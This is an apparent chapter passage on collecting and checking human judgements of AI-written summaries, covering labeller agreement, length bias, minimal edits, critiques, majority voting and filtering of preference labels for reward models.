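Even experienced labellers may agree less after a change of interface. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) tested two screens at Google with six labellers who had judged summaries for at least six months. On their usual screen, the labellers picked the best of five summaries. The new screen had more readable text, let them click a word to highlight it everywhere in the article and summaries, and asked them to choose and rank as many of the best summaries as they liked. The labellers judged 500 documents on each screen, with three people judging each document.

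Average kappa for the top choice fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one. If the five options were equally popular, two people would have picked the same summary about 67% of the time on the old screen and 57% on the new one. Labellers also took longer on the new screen. But the new screen may not have caused the fall, because the task became harder at the same time and the labellers had little practice with it. Kappa over the last 100 items was 0.52, which suggests that at least part of the loss was temporary.

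The pilot's clearest lesson was that recording how labellers used a tool was more informative than asking them about it. All six said that highlighting was useful, but one never used it and another selected 509 words. Together they selected 1,836 words, little more than one per judgement. Gooding and colleagues suspect that some labellers praised the feature because they worked for the company that had built it. The records also gave the team a sign of labellers' doubt, because how often they changed their top choice was significantly related to how well they agreed.

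*LongEval* tested the effect of highlighting the source sentences that seemed relevant to each clause, while keeping the task the same. Labellers identified planted errors 93% of the time without highlights and 92% of the time with them, whether software or the researchers chose the highlights. Software highlights cut the median time for the first five clauses of a summary from 116 to 85 seconds per clause, but labellers were slightly slower with them over all clauses. By the later clauses, they knew the source well enough to find things themselves. Most said that they still had to read the whole text. A highlight that misses the relevant sentence could mislead a labeller who hasn't read it all, so good text search may be safer.

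### Controlling for length

Length is the most important property to control for when comparing summaries, because labellers can prefer a longer summary for covering more, for looking more thorough, or for both reasons. Researchers can limit length when they prepare the summaries, tell labellers how to treat it, or adjust for it afterwards.

The 2020 project used only Reddit references of 24 to 48 tokens. Its trained models tended to write close to the upper limit, so removing very short references kept the references and model summaries similar enough in length to compare. Within this range, length influenced individual choices only modestly. When two summaries came from the same model, labellers preferred the longer one about 54% to 57% of the time.

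RoSE's correlations of more than 0.8 are consistent with this because they were between systems' averages. Averaging over 100 articles removes most of the noise in individual scores, so even a slight preference for longer summaries can determine how otherwise similar systems rank. RoSE's systems also varied more in length, with averages from about 55 to 78 words.

To adjust for the remaining difference, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their comparisons. It predicts the probability that a labeller prefers a summary by system A to one by system B:

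P(A preferred) = σ(a − b + c log(L_A/L_B)).

Here a and b are the quality scores of the two systems, L_A and L_B are the lengths of the summaries, and c measures how much length matters. The function σ turns a number into a probability, as it does in the reward model. Setting the log ratio to zero gives the predicted preference for summaries of equal length.

The paper does not report the fitted values, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose A wins 70% of comparisons, A's summaries are always 40 tokens long and B's are always 32, and c is 1.

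1. A win rate of 70% corresponds to a total inside σ of log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85.
2. Length contributes log(40/32), or 0.22.
3. Without it, 0.63 remains, and σ(0.63) is about 0.65.

A's win rate at equal length is therefore about 65%, a drop of five points like the one the team found for its larger model. Length also explained about a third of the larger model's lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate references.

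For ratings, the team used ordinary linear regression. On news, lead-3 summaries averaged 475 characters and the references 314. Lead-3's quality score rose by 0.34 points for each extra 100 characters, so cutting its summaries by 161 characters to match the references should lower the score by 0.34 × 1.61, or 0.55 points, from 6.23 to 5.68.

These adjustments become unreliable when the lengths barely overlap. The larger Reddit-trained model's news summaries averaged 175 characters and scored 5.25, with scores rising 0.87 points per 100 characters. Extrapolating to 314 characters gives 6.46, higher than any system the team tested. But the model's summary lengths had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so it hardly ever wrote summaries that long. The prediction can't be trusted until labellers have scored longer summaries from the same model.

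Adjusting scores for length can also remove a real advantage. If the task allows 48 tokens and a system uses them to include another important point, its summaries are better for that task. In RoSE, the GSum system's summaries averaged 78 words and scored 44.5 for content units, while the GLOBAL system's averaged 56 words and scored 36.4. RoSE's penalty for exceeding the reference's length lowered the scores to 34.9 and 34.1, cutting the gap from 8.1 points to 0.8. Researchers should publish both the adjusted and unadjusted scores, since a reader with little space and a reader who wants detail need different ones.

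### The order and choice of pairs

Labellers may favour whichever summary appears first, especially when they are tired or indifferent. Suppose a labeller automatically picks the summary on the left in 20% of comparisons and judges the rest properly. If two systems are equally good and A is always on the left, A will win 60% of the time (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50). Randomising the order brings A's expected win rate back to 50%.

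Randomising the order does not recover the wasted judgements. If 20% of judgements are wasted and summary A should win 70% of the time, it will win only 66% (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.70). A large gap between the win rates of left and right summaries is therefore worth investigating even after randomisation. Ziegler's team randomised the order in its final evaluations. Liu's team did the same and also hid which summary was human-written.

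Researchers also have to choose which summaries to compare. In the 2020 project, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% to about 85%. The lowest rate was for the least proficient labellers comparing two varied samples from one trained policy, and the highest was for the most proficient comparing a reference summary with a sample from an imitation model. A team could raise its agreement rate by using more pairs with an obvious winner, even if its labellers got no better.

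Researchers also learn little from obvious pairs. In the reward model's formula, the information one label gives about the gap between two summaries is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of labellers who would pick the first. A pair that splits people 95 to 5 gives about a fifth as much information as one that splits them evenly. But two nearly identical summaries may also split people evenly, and it hardly matters which of them wins. The best pairs are close in overall quality but differ in a way researchers care about, such as when one summary has a small error and the other leaves out a point.

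About 44% of the comparisons behind Stiennon and colleagues' final reward model included a reference summary, and about 41% were between two summaries by the same policy. A few easy pairs help identify labellers who aren't paying attention, but agreement on those pairs is weak evidence of how well labellers handle hard ones.

### How many items are enough

In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) concluded that 50 articles are enough to tell which of two systems people prefer. Freelancers ranked summaries by FlanT5-XXL, StableLM and GPT-4 for 100 articles from each of three news collections. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of 25 and 50 articles, and report that the winner never changed in the samples of 50.

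This is hard to reconcile with their own CNN/Daily Mail result, in which labellers preferred StableLM to FlanT5 only 54% of the time. If each article counts as one win or loss, about a quarter of random samples of 50, drawn with replacement, should favour FlanT5. Averaging several labellers' rankings would lower that share, but probably not to zero.

The number of articles required depends mainly on how close the systems are. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, with one verdict per article and no ties, it is roughly

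n = 2/(p − 0.5)²,

where p is the true win rate of the better system. A win rate of 70% needs about 50 articles, 60% needs 200, and 54% needs 1,250. Fifty articles are therefore enough to confirm a clear winner but not to separate two good systems.

RoSE reached a similar conclusion for content units. With 50 to 100 articles, the chance of detecting a difference between two systems reached 80% only when they were more than five points apart on a version of ROUGE. The ROUGE gap was used as a stand-in for the true difference in quality. For systems one or two points apart, the chance was about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with 500. A test that finds no significant difference between two similar systems may have used too few articles.

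Adding more articles does not correct for asking the wrong question. StableLM beat GPT-4 in only 21% of overall rankings on CNN/Daily Mail, but in 76% when Shaib and colleagues asked which summary best captured the main details of the event, a difference far larger than most sampling errors. A team should decide what its readers need from a summary, and word the question to match, before it pays for a larger sample.

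## Collecting edits and written corrections

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to correct a summary or describe what is wrong with it, because careful people can disagree about which of several faulty summaries is best.

Suppose a summary gives the wrong date and leaves out the ending, and two labellers disagree about which fault is worse. If they compare it with another summary, they may pick different winners, and the researchers cannot tell whether either labeller was careless. If they correct it instead, one fixes the date and the other adds the ending, and each can check the other's correction against the source and accept that it fixed a real fault. This method only works for summaries that have faults to correct.

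The researchers hoped that this would make poor work easier to spot, but they did not test the idea. They doubted that collecting and averaging more comparisons would solve all the practical problems. A correction shows how to improve one summary, but not whether a completely different one would have been better, for example because the original misses the point of the post.

### Asking for a minimal edit

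A minimal edit is the smallest change to a summary that makes it better or removes an error. Suppose a summary reads "The council approved the plan to close the library", but in the article the council rejected it. The minimal edit replaces "approved" with "rejected". The labeller should not rephrase clear sentences, add background or adjust the tone, even if they would have written the summary differently. "After a heated debate, councillors voted down the plan to close the town's only library" also corrects the error, but it is longer and livelier, and it adds two details.

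Researchers can turn an edit into training data by treating it as a comparison in which the edited summary is preferred, then applying the usual loss. When the two versions differ by one word, the reward model can reduce this loss only by scoring "rejected" above "approved" for this article. The full rewrite is also correctly preferred, but the model could also reduce the loss by rewarding length or lively writing, so that pair shows much less clearly why the edited summary is better.

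### The 2020 edit test

Stiennon and colleagues used minimal edits to test their reward models rather than to train them. They asked labellers to improve existing summaries, which were either references or the output of a model trained to imitate references. Other labellers then chose between each original and its edit without knowing which was which. The researchers scored the same pairs with reward models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

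| Edits that made the summary | People preferred the edit | Smaller reward model preferred it | Larger reward model preferred it | Larger model agreed with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% | 80.2% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 81.2% | 83.7% | 76.7% |

These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones, with no explanation: 84.1% for people, 79.4% for the smaller model and 82.8% for the larger one. For edits that shortened the summary, it gives 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the larger model.

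People recognised the edited version more reliably than they agreed on ordinary comparisons, where agreement was about 73%. This fits the 2019 argument, but the difference is partly built into the test, because one version of each pair was meant to be better.

Most of the edits added words, which misleadingly brings the larger reward model within two points of human performance. The overall averages imply that only about 24% of edits made the summary shorter, so a rule that always picked the longer version would have preferred the edit about 76% of the time without assessing its content. With equal numbers of shortening and lengthening edits, people would have preferred the edit 82.4% of the time and the larger model 77.6%, a gap of nearly five points.

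People also preferred lengthening edits more often than shortening ones. They may have been biased towards length, or adding a missing point may simply help more than cutting a few words. The difference between people and the larger model is better evidence of bias, because both judged the same pairs. The model chose lengthening edits about as often as people did but shortening edits ten percentage points less often, so it apparently favoured length more than they did. In another test, the larger model preferred a post's title to the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time.

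The last column of the table also shows no sign that the larger model could predict which longer edits people would reject. Its choices on lengthening edits agreed with people's 80.2% of the time. Because both usually chose the edit, they would have agreed 80.3% of the time even if their choices were unrelated (0.886 × 0.892 + 0.114 × 0.108). This calculation is approximate because the agreement figures leave out pairs where the person was uncertain.

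The paper prints seven of the edits with the change in reward. In one summary, the writer has a crush on a girl who does not like them, and adds "I don't like her". The labeller changed "don't" to "still", and the reward rose by 0.64. Under the reward model's formula, that rise predicts a 65% chance that a labeller would prefer the edit, which is modest for a correction that reverses the meaning.

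In another, a friend sees a picture of the writer's tarantula and smashes the writer's phone. The labeller changed the end of the summary from the loss of a good friend to the loss of a good phone. This time the reward fell by 0.64, which implies about a one-in-three chance that the edited summary would be preferred to the original. The researchers picked the seven examples at random from small edits that had changed the reward by more than 0.5, so the examples do not show how often a correction barely changed the reward.

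Researchers should not assume that every edit improves a summary. By the blind readers' judgement, that assumption would mislabel about one pair in seven, and nearly one in four among pairs where the edit shortened the summary.

Some of these apparent failures were probably mistakes by the readers, who can easily miss a small correction. If readers pick the wrong version 10% of the time, the result would be consistent with 94.5% of the edits being real improvements (0.945 × 0.90 + 0.055 × 0.10 = 0.856). Edits may therefore give cleaner labels than ordinary comparisons, even without a second reader. The mistakes still matter if they all favour the same feature, such as length.

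### Corrections of factual errors

Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, asked people to correct only one kind of fault. Their dataset, DeFacto, contains 2,561 summaries of BBC articles from XSum, all written by a summarisation model called PEGASUS. Workers on Mechanical Turk who had passed a qualification test went through six steps:

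1. Decide whether the article supports everything in the summary.
2. If it does not, say whether the summary misreads the article, adds something that is not there, or both.
3. Explain the verdict.
4. Select a sentence from the article as evidence.
5. Write an instruction for correcting the summary, using a template such as "remove" or "replace".
6. Correct the summary with "minimal, necessary modifications".

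One summary reported that the BBC had denied faking a scene of an iguana chased by snakes in *Planet Earth II*. The worker explained that the article never named the series, wrote an instruction to remove the name, and deleted it from the summary. The scene was in *Planet Earth II*, so the edit removed a true detail, but a strict rule against adding information that isn't in the article requires that edit.

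The workers found errors in 71% of the summaries. On a sample that three people labelled, chance-corrected agreement on whether there was any error was 0.53. It was 0.56 for added information but only 0.19 for misreadings of the article. This is a problem for the 2019 argument, which depends on people at least being able to agree on whether a fault is real.

The corrections also varied between workers. Different workers' corrections of the same summary had an average ROUGE score of 71.8 out of 100 with each other, while corrected summaries scored 75.8 against the originals. Two corrections therefore differed from each other about as much as a correction differed from its original. Careful workers can make different corrections, because one may delete a wrong name while another replaces it with the right one. Researchers should check whether each correction removes the error rather than whether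 the corrections match.

DeFacto's edits made summaries about 13% shorter on average, whereas most of the 2020 edits made them longer. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. People asked to improve a summary in any way often add a missing point, but people asked to fix unsupported statements often just delete them. A reward model could learn to favour short summaries if trained only on DeFacto's pairs, or long ones if trained only on edits like those from 2020. Teams that train on edits should check how many add words and how many remove them.

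Correcting the summaries also made them less like the references. Their average ROUGE score fell from 48.0 to 40.3, even though the corrected versions scored much higher on two automatic checks of accuracy. Liu, Deb and colleagues suggest that the references and the original summaries had similar errors.

The team then trained a model called T0pp to make the corrections itself, using only summaries with known errors. The table shows how much the workers' written feedback helped. Accuracy is an automatic score from 0 to 1.

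| What the model received | ROUGE score against the human correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No editing (the original summary) | 76.0 | 0.70 |
| Article and summary | 77.0 | 0.84 |
| The same, plus the explanation | 81.8 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the instruction | 88.7 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus both | 89.2 | 0.91 |
| Human correction | 100 | 0.91 |

When a model corrected 100 summaries using instructions, people judged 97 of the corrected versions more accurate than the originals. Because an instruction such as "remove the name of the series" states what to change, this result shows only that the model could carry out a correction, not that it could find the error. When another trained model wrote the instructions, people found 39% useful and a further 31% partly useful.

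The general-purpose models of the time had difficulty keeping edits small. GPT-3.5 produced accurate corrections when it had the instructions, but they scored only 72.2 against the human corrections, lower than the unedited summaries did. The same comparison is a simple way to check whether a newer model keeps its edits small.

### Edits that people make in their own work

Correcting summaries is slow work. DeFacto's pay rates imply that it takes six to ten minutes per summary. Some professionals already correct AI-written text as part of their jobs, so collecting their edits costs almost nothing extra.

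Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, used edits by doctors and medical scribes. An app recorded doctors' conversations with patients and drafted sections of the clinical notes, which the users then corrected. The dataset covers 215 conversations with ten doctors and contains about 4,200 short passages, each with a draft and an edited version. The users received no special instructions, but most of their edits were small, and they changed only about 6% of the text. About 46% of the text differed between the drafts and notes that people had written independently.

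Their training method, SALT, uses both versions of each passage. Software first lines up the words of the draft with those of the edit. Suppose the draft reads "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the user changes it to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The words "patient" and "aspirin" stay, while "takes", "one" and "daily" go. Training then makes the model more likely to write the words that the user kept or added, and less likely to write those that the user removed. If p is the probability that the model gives to a word, the two losses are

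−log p for a word to encourage, and −log(1 − p) for a word to discourage.

If the model gives "daily" a probability of 0.6 at that point in the draft, the loss is 0.92. Reducing the probability to 0.1 cuts the loss to 0.11.

The gains were small. A T5 model trained only on the edited versions scored 57.8 on ROUGE against other edited notes. Training on both versions raised this to 58.4, and the score for matching medical terms rose from 61.0 to 62.1. The model also became worse at its original task, writing notes from an older collection of conversations. Mixing in examples from that collection, and treating its human-written notes as edits, almost entirely solved this problem and raised the ROUGE score on the edited notes to 60.4.

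Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using each edit as the winner and its draft as the loser. SALT scored 39.4 on ROUGE, and DPO scored 37.9 and 37.2 with two settings. Training only on the edited text scored 38.1. The researchers suggest that DPO scored lower because it penalises the whole draft, although most of the draft's words also appear in the edit. SALT penalises only the words that the user changed.

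This is weak evidence for a general advantage. The comparison used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, tiny even in 2023, and only two DPO settings. ROUGE also measures how closely a note matches the doctors' edits, including any purely stylistic changes. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not ask people to judge the new notes. Two medical students ranked summaries of 25 examples from the older collection and preferred the version of SALT that mixed in earlier data.

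### Written critiques

A labeller can also describe a fault and leave someone else to fix it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected critiques for another OpenAI project in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Labellers marked whether the summary had any flaws, described a flaw and wrote an improved version. One summary describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. The improved version adds "in the video game Minecraft" and changes almost nothing else.

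The researchers used these critiques, and labellers' verdicts on whether other critiques were helpful, to train a model to write critiques of its own. They then tested whether the model's critiques helped labellers find flaws in summaries. The summaries were written by the model, by people doing their best and by people deliberately hiding a flaw. Some labellers worked alone, and others could see up to eight of the model's critiques. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws, in roughly the same time per flaw.

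For the summaries with hidden flaws, the people who had written them judged the results:

| | Without help | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers found the hidden flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |

The figures for unassisted labellers come close to testing the 2019 argument directly. These labellers usually missed the flaw that the writer had planted, but the writer still accepted nearly three quarters of their critiques. People can therefore notice different faults and still recognise each other's as real. But the writer rejected more than a quarter of the critiques, so researchers should get a second opinion before treating a critique as correct.

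With the model's help, labellers also found flaws in 78% of ordinary model-written summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor faults or missing points, though labellers also found more serious errors. They edited only 15% of the model's critiques that they used, so much of the resulting feedback was in the model's words. The share of valid critiques stayed stable, which suggests that labellers were not simply accepting everything, but a model that consistently misses certain flaws could lead the people checking its work to miss them too.

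In this project, the evidence that critiques help a model improve its own summaries was weaker than the evidence that they help people judge summaries. The largest models wrote better revisions when given a critique chosen as the most helpful of several. However, writing eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best one seemed to work at least as well.

### Editing by habit and taste

If people changed only what was wrong, the amount of editing would show how bad the original was. Yao and colleagues suggest that a simple rule, such as the percentage of text changed, could turn edits into scores, though they note that this has been little studied.

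Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, give a strong reason to doubt this. They recruited 72 people with experience in writing, journalism or communication to summarise Reddit posts or BBC articles. A third wrote from scratch, a third edited model-written summaries, and a third edited the reference summaries. Other people then rated the results. The researchers found no strong relation between the quality of the summary someone received and how much they changed it.

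They attribute this partly to differences in editing style. One person ignored the supplied summaries entirely, and another rewrote them all to suit their own taste, saying "I just did it my way". Others kept the supplied summary's choice of points, even when they might have chosen differently themselves. Lai and colleagues note that Moramarco and colleagues saw the same differences in 2021 among three physicians editing clinical notes. One changed AI-written notes only when they had substantial problems, while another edited them extensively.

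A lightly edited summary may therefore be good, or its editor may have been undemanding. A team that uses the amount of editing as a signal of quality should at least compare each person's changes with that person's own average. Lai's participants were not asked to keep their changes small, so clear instructions to make minimal edits might strengthen the relation between the amount of editing and quality.

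Editing improved the supplied summaries in both collections. On Reddit, however, people who wrote from scratch produced better summaries than people who edited, and on news the difference was not significant. Some participants thought the supplied text had distracted them from working out the main points themselves. Editing is therefore better suited to fixing specific faults than to collecting the best summaries people can write.

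An editor can be satisfied with a summary that other people would reject. In Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Interactive Editing for Text Summarization*, three people edited AI-written drafts until they were satisfied, which took about 15 minutes per document. The share of summaries with made-up content fell from 12% to 4%. But people who had not worked on those documents still rejected 31.7% of the edited summaries, compared with 48.3% of the drafts, and accepted only 30.8% of the edited summaries without further changes. With just three people, these figures depend heavily on individual taste, but differences in taste are also a reason not to rely on the editor's opinion alone.

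### Checks on edits

The first check is a limit on edit distance, the smallest number of words an editor would have to add, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. Changing "approved" to "rejected" gives a distance of 1. For a Reddit summary of 24 to 48 tokens, a team might start with a limit of about five words and adjust it after a trial.

Limiting labellers to one continuous passage does not ensure small edits, because the passage can still be long. The number of changed words needs its own limit. In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) had three AI models plant errors in summaries, either by replacing one passage or by rewriting the whole summary. For all three models, the researchers judged slightly fewer of the one-passage edits to be small and controlled. With GPT-4 Turbo, 87% of the one-passage edits met this standard, compared with 90% of the full rewrites.

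A strict limit on edits can push labellers towards trivial corrections, such as fixing the punctuation in a summary that misses the main point. Labellers should therefore be able to mark a summary as needing a full rewrite. The team can keep rewrites separate from minimal edits, because it is harder to tell which change improved a rewritten summary.

The second check is a blind comparison, as in the 2020 test. A reader sees the source alongside both versions, which are shown in random order, and chooses the better one without knowing which is the edit. Software can highlight the differing words in both versions, which should make small corrections easier to spot without revealing who wrote each version.

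Discarding every edit that the reader rejects would waste good data. In the earlier example, 94.5% of edits were real improvements and readers were wrong 10% of the time. Keeping only the edits that readers preferred would reduce the share of bad edits from 5.5% to about 0.6%, but about two thirds of the discarded edits would be good. Sending the rejected pairs to another reader would be better, especially when the edit made the summary shorter.

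Finally, labellers need a "no change needed" option. Without one, they have to alter good summaries, and the resulting pairs reflect taste or habit. DeFacto's workers found nothing to correct in 29% of summaries. Liu, Deb and colleagues trained a model to decide whether to edit a summary, and used these unchanged summaries as correct answers so that it would learn when not to edit.

The option also lets careless labellers finish quickly. Even labellers who are trying can miss many flaws, as the 27% success rate on hidden flaws shows. A team can mix in some summaries with planted errors and some that several careful readers have found faultless. Labellers who leave the planted errors in are missing faults, and those who keep changing the faultless summaries are editing to their own taste.

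## Checking labels, combining them and deciding what to discard

Researchers can check an edit against the source, but a comparison records only which summary the annotator chose. That record doesn't show whether the choice was a mistake, so researchers have to judge the labels mostly by comparing them with each other.

### Checks during labelling

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, but they drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's items from a pool that other labellers also judged. They treated the resulting agreement rates as "crude measures of quality".

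Agreement rates are crude partly because shared comparisons accumulate slowly. A labeller who has judged 500 comparisons, 15% of them shared, has only 75 judgements that can be checked against other labellers'. If the labeller's long-run agreement rate is 72%, the observed rate has a standard error of about five points and could easily come out at 65% or 80%. After 2,000 comparisons, the standard error is still 2.6 points.

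A shared pool also can't reveal a mistake that most labellers make. To find one, researchers have to label some of the same items themselves, as the 2020 team occasionally did.

Benchmark items, which have trusted answers, are best for catching carelessness, provided the answers are obvious. Suppose attentive labellers get each item right 95% of the time and the pass mark is 15 out of 20. Someone clicking at random passes 2% of the time, and an attentive labeller almost never fails. On hard comparisons, the same pass mark would also fail some good labellers, as it would in a recruitment test. The items also need replacing whenever the policy changes, or they will stop resembling the work, as happened in 2019.

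Attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, only show whether someone is reading. In the rating datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, even people who passed attention checks sometimes gave inconsistent scores.

None of these checks is designed to catch labeller drift, a gradual change in the standard that labellers apply. Drift can happen when new people join or when experienced labellers become less tolerant of a common fault. Stiennon's team watched for it by including some comparisons between the imitation model's summaries and reference summaries in most batches, and tracking how often labellers preferred one to the other. The rate stayed roughly constant.

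This check takes little effort but is not very sensitive. With 400 such comparisons per batch and a rate near 50%, the difference between two batches has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a shift of less than about seven points could be noise. The two systems must also stay the same. The project's imitation model went through at least four versions, and a better version would change the rate even if labellers' standards had not changed. The rate can also stay steady when changes in those standards cancel out, such as a growing tolerance of errors alongside a growing dislike of short summaries. Sending out some of the same pairs again would show whether individual verdicts had changed.

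### Agreement and difficulty

Agreement rates depend on the pairs as well as on the people. These are the figures for the 2020 project:

| What people compared | A labeller and a researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Two varied samples from one trained policy | about 65% (weakest labellers) | about 65% |
| The reward model's training data, on average | 73% ± 3 | not reported |
| A varied sample from an imitation model and the reference | about 85% (strongest labellers) | about 80% |
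| Comparisons that the researchers had discussed | not applicable | about 95% |

On the hardest pairs, the weakest labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. An agreement rate of 65% may therefore be poor for easy comparisons but as good as anyone could expect for hard ones.

Comparisons may also get harder as the model improves. Two labellers agreed 71% of the time (± 2.6) when both summaries came from the larger imitation model, and 60% of the time (± 5.9) when both came from the same-sized model trained on human judgements. The margins are wide, but a fall like this makes sense if a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes. A team that sees agreement drop in later batches should compare agreement on similar pairs before blaming the labellers.

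The 95% figure comes from comparisons that the researchers had already talked over, so it is not a realistic target for people judging alone.

### The value of extra labels

Several people can judge the same comparison and the majority verdict can become the label. To estimate how much this helps, suppose that every comparison has a true answer, that each person finds it with probability q, and that people make their mistakes independently. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

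A = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

In the 2020 training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time. Under these assumptions, each was right about 83% of the time. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are, which has probability

q²(3 − 2q) = 0.92.

The majority agrees with an equally reliable researcher when both are right or both are wrong, or 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 0.78. The same calculation for other numbers of labels shows how quickly the benefit shrinks:

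| Labels per comparison | Majority matches the true answer | Majority agrees with a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 78% |
| 5 | 96% | 81% |
| No limit | 100% | 83% |

Where Stiennon's team had enough shared comparisons to test this, a vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%. On pairs from the smaller imitation model, agreement with researchers was 78% for single labellers and 84% (± 3.3) for groups of three or more.

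The close match does not prove the assumptions. On those imitation-model pairs, labellers agreed with researchers more often than labellers agreed with each other (69%) or researchers agreed with each other (73%). If mistakes were independent, agreement between the two groups should fall between the rates within each group. The discrepancy is a little over two standard errors, and the three figures may rest on different comparisons, so it casts doubt on the model but does not refute it.

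The assumption of equal difficulty matters most. Suppose 44% of pairs have an obvious winner and people judge the other 56% by tossing a coin. Two labellers will again agree 72% of the time (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.50), but a vote of three will agree with a researcher no more often than one person does. The observed rise to 77% rules out this extreme case, though any real dataset probably contains some pairs that people judge at random.

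A majority vote is less accurate than a single label when most labellers make the same mistake. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, labellers working without help found a deliberately hidden flaw only 27% of the time. If a comparison turned on such a flaw and everyone who missed it chose the wrong summary, a single label would be right 27% of the time and a majority of three only 18%, and adding labellers would make the wrong answer look more certain.

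There may also be no true answer, as with the wedding-dress post that split labellers four to three. A majority label records such a split only as a win for one summary. Keeping the individual votes takes no extra effort and lets researchers train on the split rather than the majority label.

### More labels or more comparisons

Instead of collecting another label for an old comparison, a team could label a new one. Reading the source takes just as long either way, and a model can generate new summaries at almost no cost.

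Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. If they had used the same number of labels to take a majority vote of three on each comparison, they would have had a third as many comparisons. That is about 1.6 fewer doublings (log₂ 3), which would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points. Voting would have been worthwhile only if the cleaner labels raised accuracy by more than that.

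Labelling new comparisons is probably more useful for training than labelling the same ones three times. When errors are random, the value of a label is roughly proportional to (2q − 1)², where q is the probability that the label is correct, because its signal shrinks with 2q − 1 while its noise stays about the same. At 72% agreement between labellers, this comes to 0.44 for a single label and 0.72 for a majority of three, so the majority label is worth about 1.6 single labels but requires three. A team can get the same majority verdict with fewer labels by asking for a third only when the first two differ. This takes 2.28 labels on average, which is still more than 1.6, so new comparisons remain the better use of labels.

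This calculation is rough, and the 2020 team did not test it by training a reward model on an equal budget of majority labels. But they usually collected one label per comparison, which is consistent with it. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, more than doubling the data did, so a team should consider a larger model before paying for thousands more hours of labelling.

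Extra labels are more useful in a test set. Under the same assumptions, even a perfect reward model would match only 83% of single labels, but 92% of majority labels. Noise makes good and bad models look more alike. If one model is truly three points more accurate than another, the measured gap will be two points with single labels and 2.5 with majority votes of three. With a small test set, this difference can change which model a team keeps.

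### Why filtering did not help

Deleting bad labels is another way to improve the average label, but dropping low-confidence labels made the 2020 reward model worse, and dropping the weakest labellers did not improve it. Stiennon's team do not report the size of these effects.

If each doubling of the data adds 1.1 points, discarding 30% of it loses about 0.6 points, before counting any benefit from cleaner labels.

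By the same rough measure of a label's value, including weak labellers helps if they are a small share of the total, their errors are random, and their margin over guessing, 2q − 1, is more than half the other labellers' margin. When the others are right 83% of the time, the break-even point is 67%. A labeller at that point would agree with a researcher only about 61% of the time. The weakest labellers in the 2020 project reached about 65% agreement on the hardest pairs, so it isn't surprising that dropping them brought no improvement.

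This argument does not apply to labellers whose errors are all biased in the same direction. Someone who always picks the longer summary might also agree with researchers 65% of the time, and a reward model would easily learn that rule. Before deciding whether to drop a labeller, researchers should check what kinds of pairs they and the labeller disagree on, as well as how often they disagree.

Filtering makes more sense for test data. To choose between reward models, the 2020 team used only held-out labels above each person's confidence threshold. This gives a cleaner test but removes many close comparisons, so a model will score higher than it would on ordinary comparisons.

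### Choosing comparisons by agreement

Some teams discard comparisons on which labelers disagree, instead of removing the labelers who disagree with others. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on the 2020 data. They took comparisons with more than one label and built four training sets of 2,000 each. One had the highest agreement, another the lowest, a third had a spread of agreement like that in the original data, and the fourth was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other comparisons.

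The model trained on the spread of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries from *SummEval*. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Training set | Coherence | Accuracy | Fluency | Relevance |
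|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

High agreement can be a poor target because it partly measures how different the two summaries are. Under the reward model's formula, if 95% of people would pick the better summary, two labellers will agree about 90% of the time. If 60% would, they will agree 52% of the time, however careful they are. Selecting pairs for high agreement therefore favours those with an obvious winner. Gooding and Mansoor warn that a model trained on these may learn only superficial signs of quality. They suggest generating obvious pairs automatically and having people label the subtle ones.

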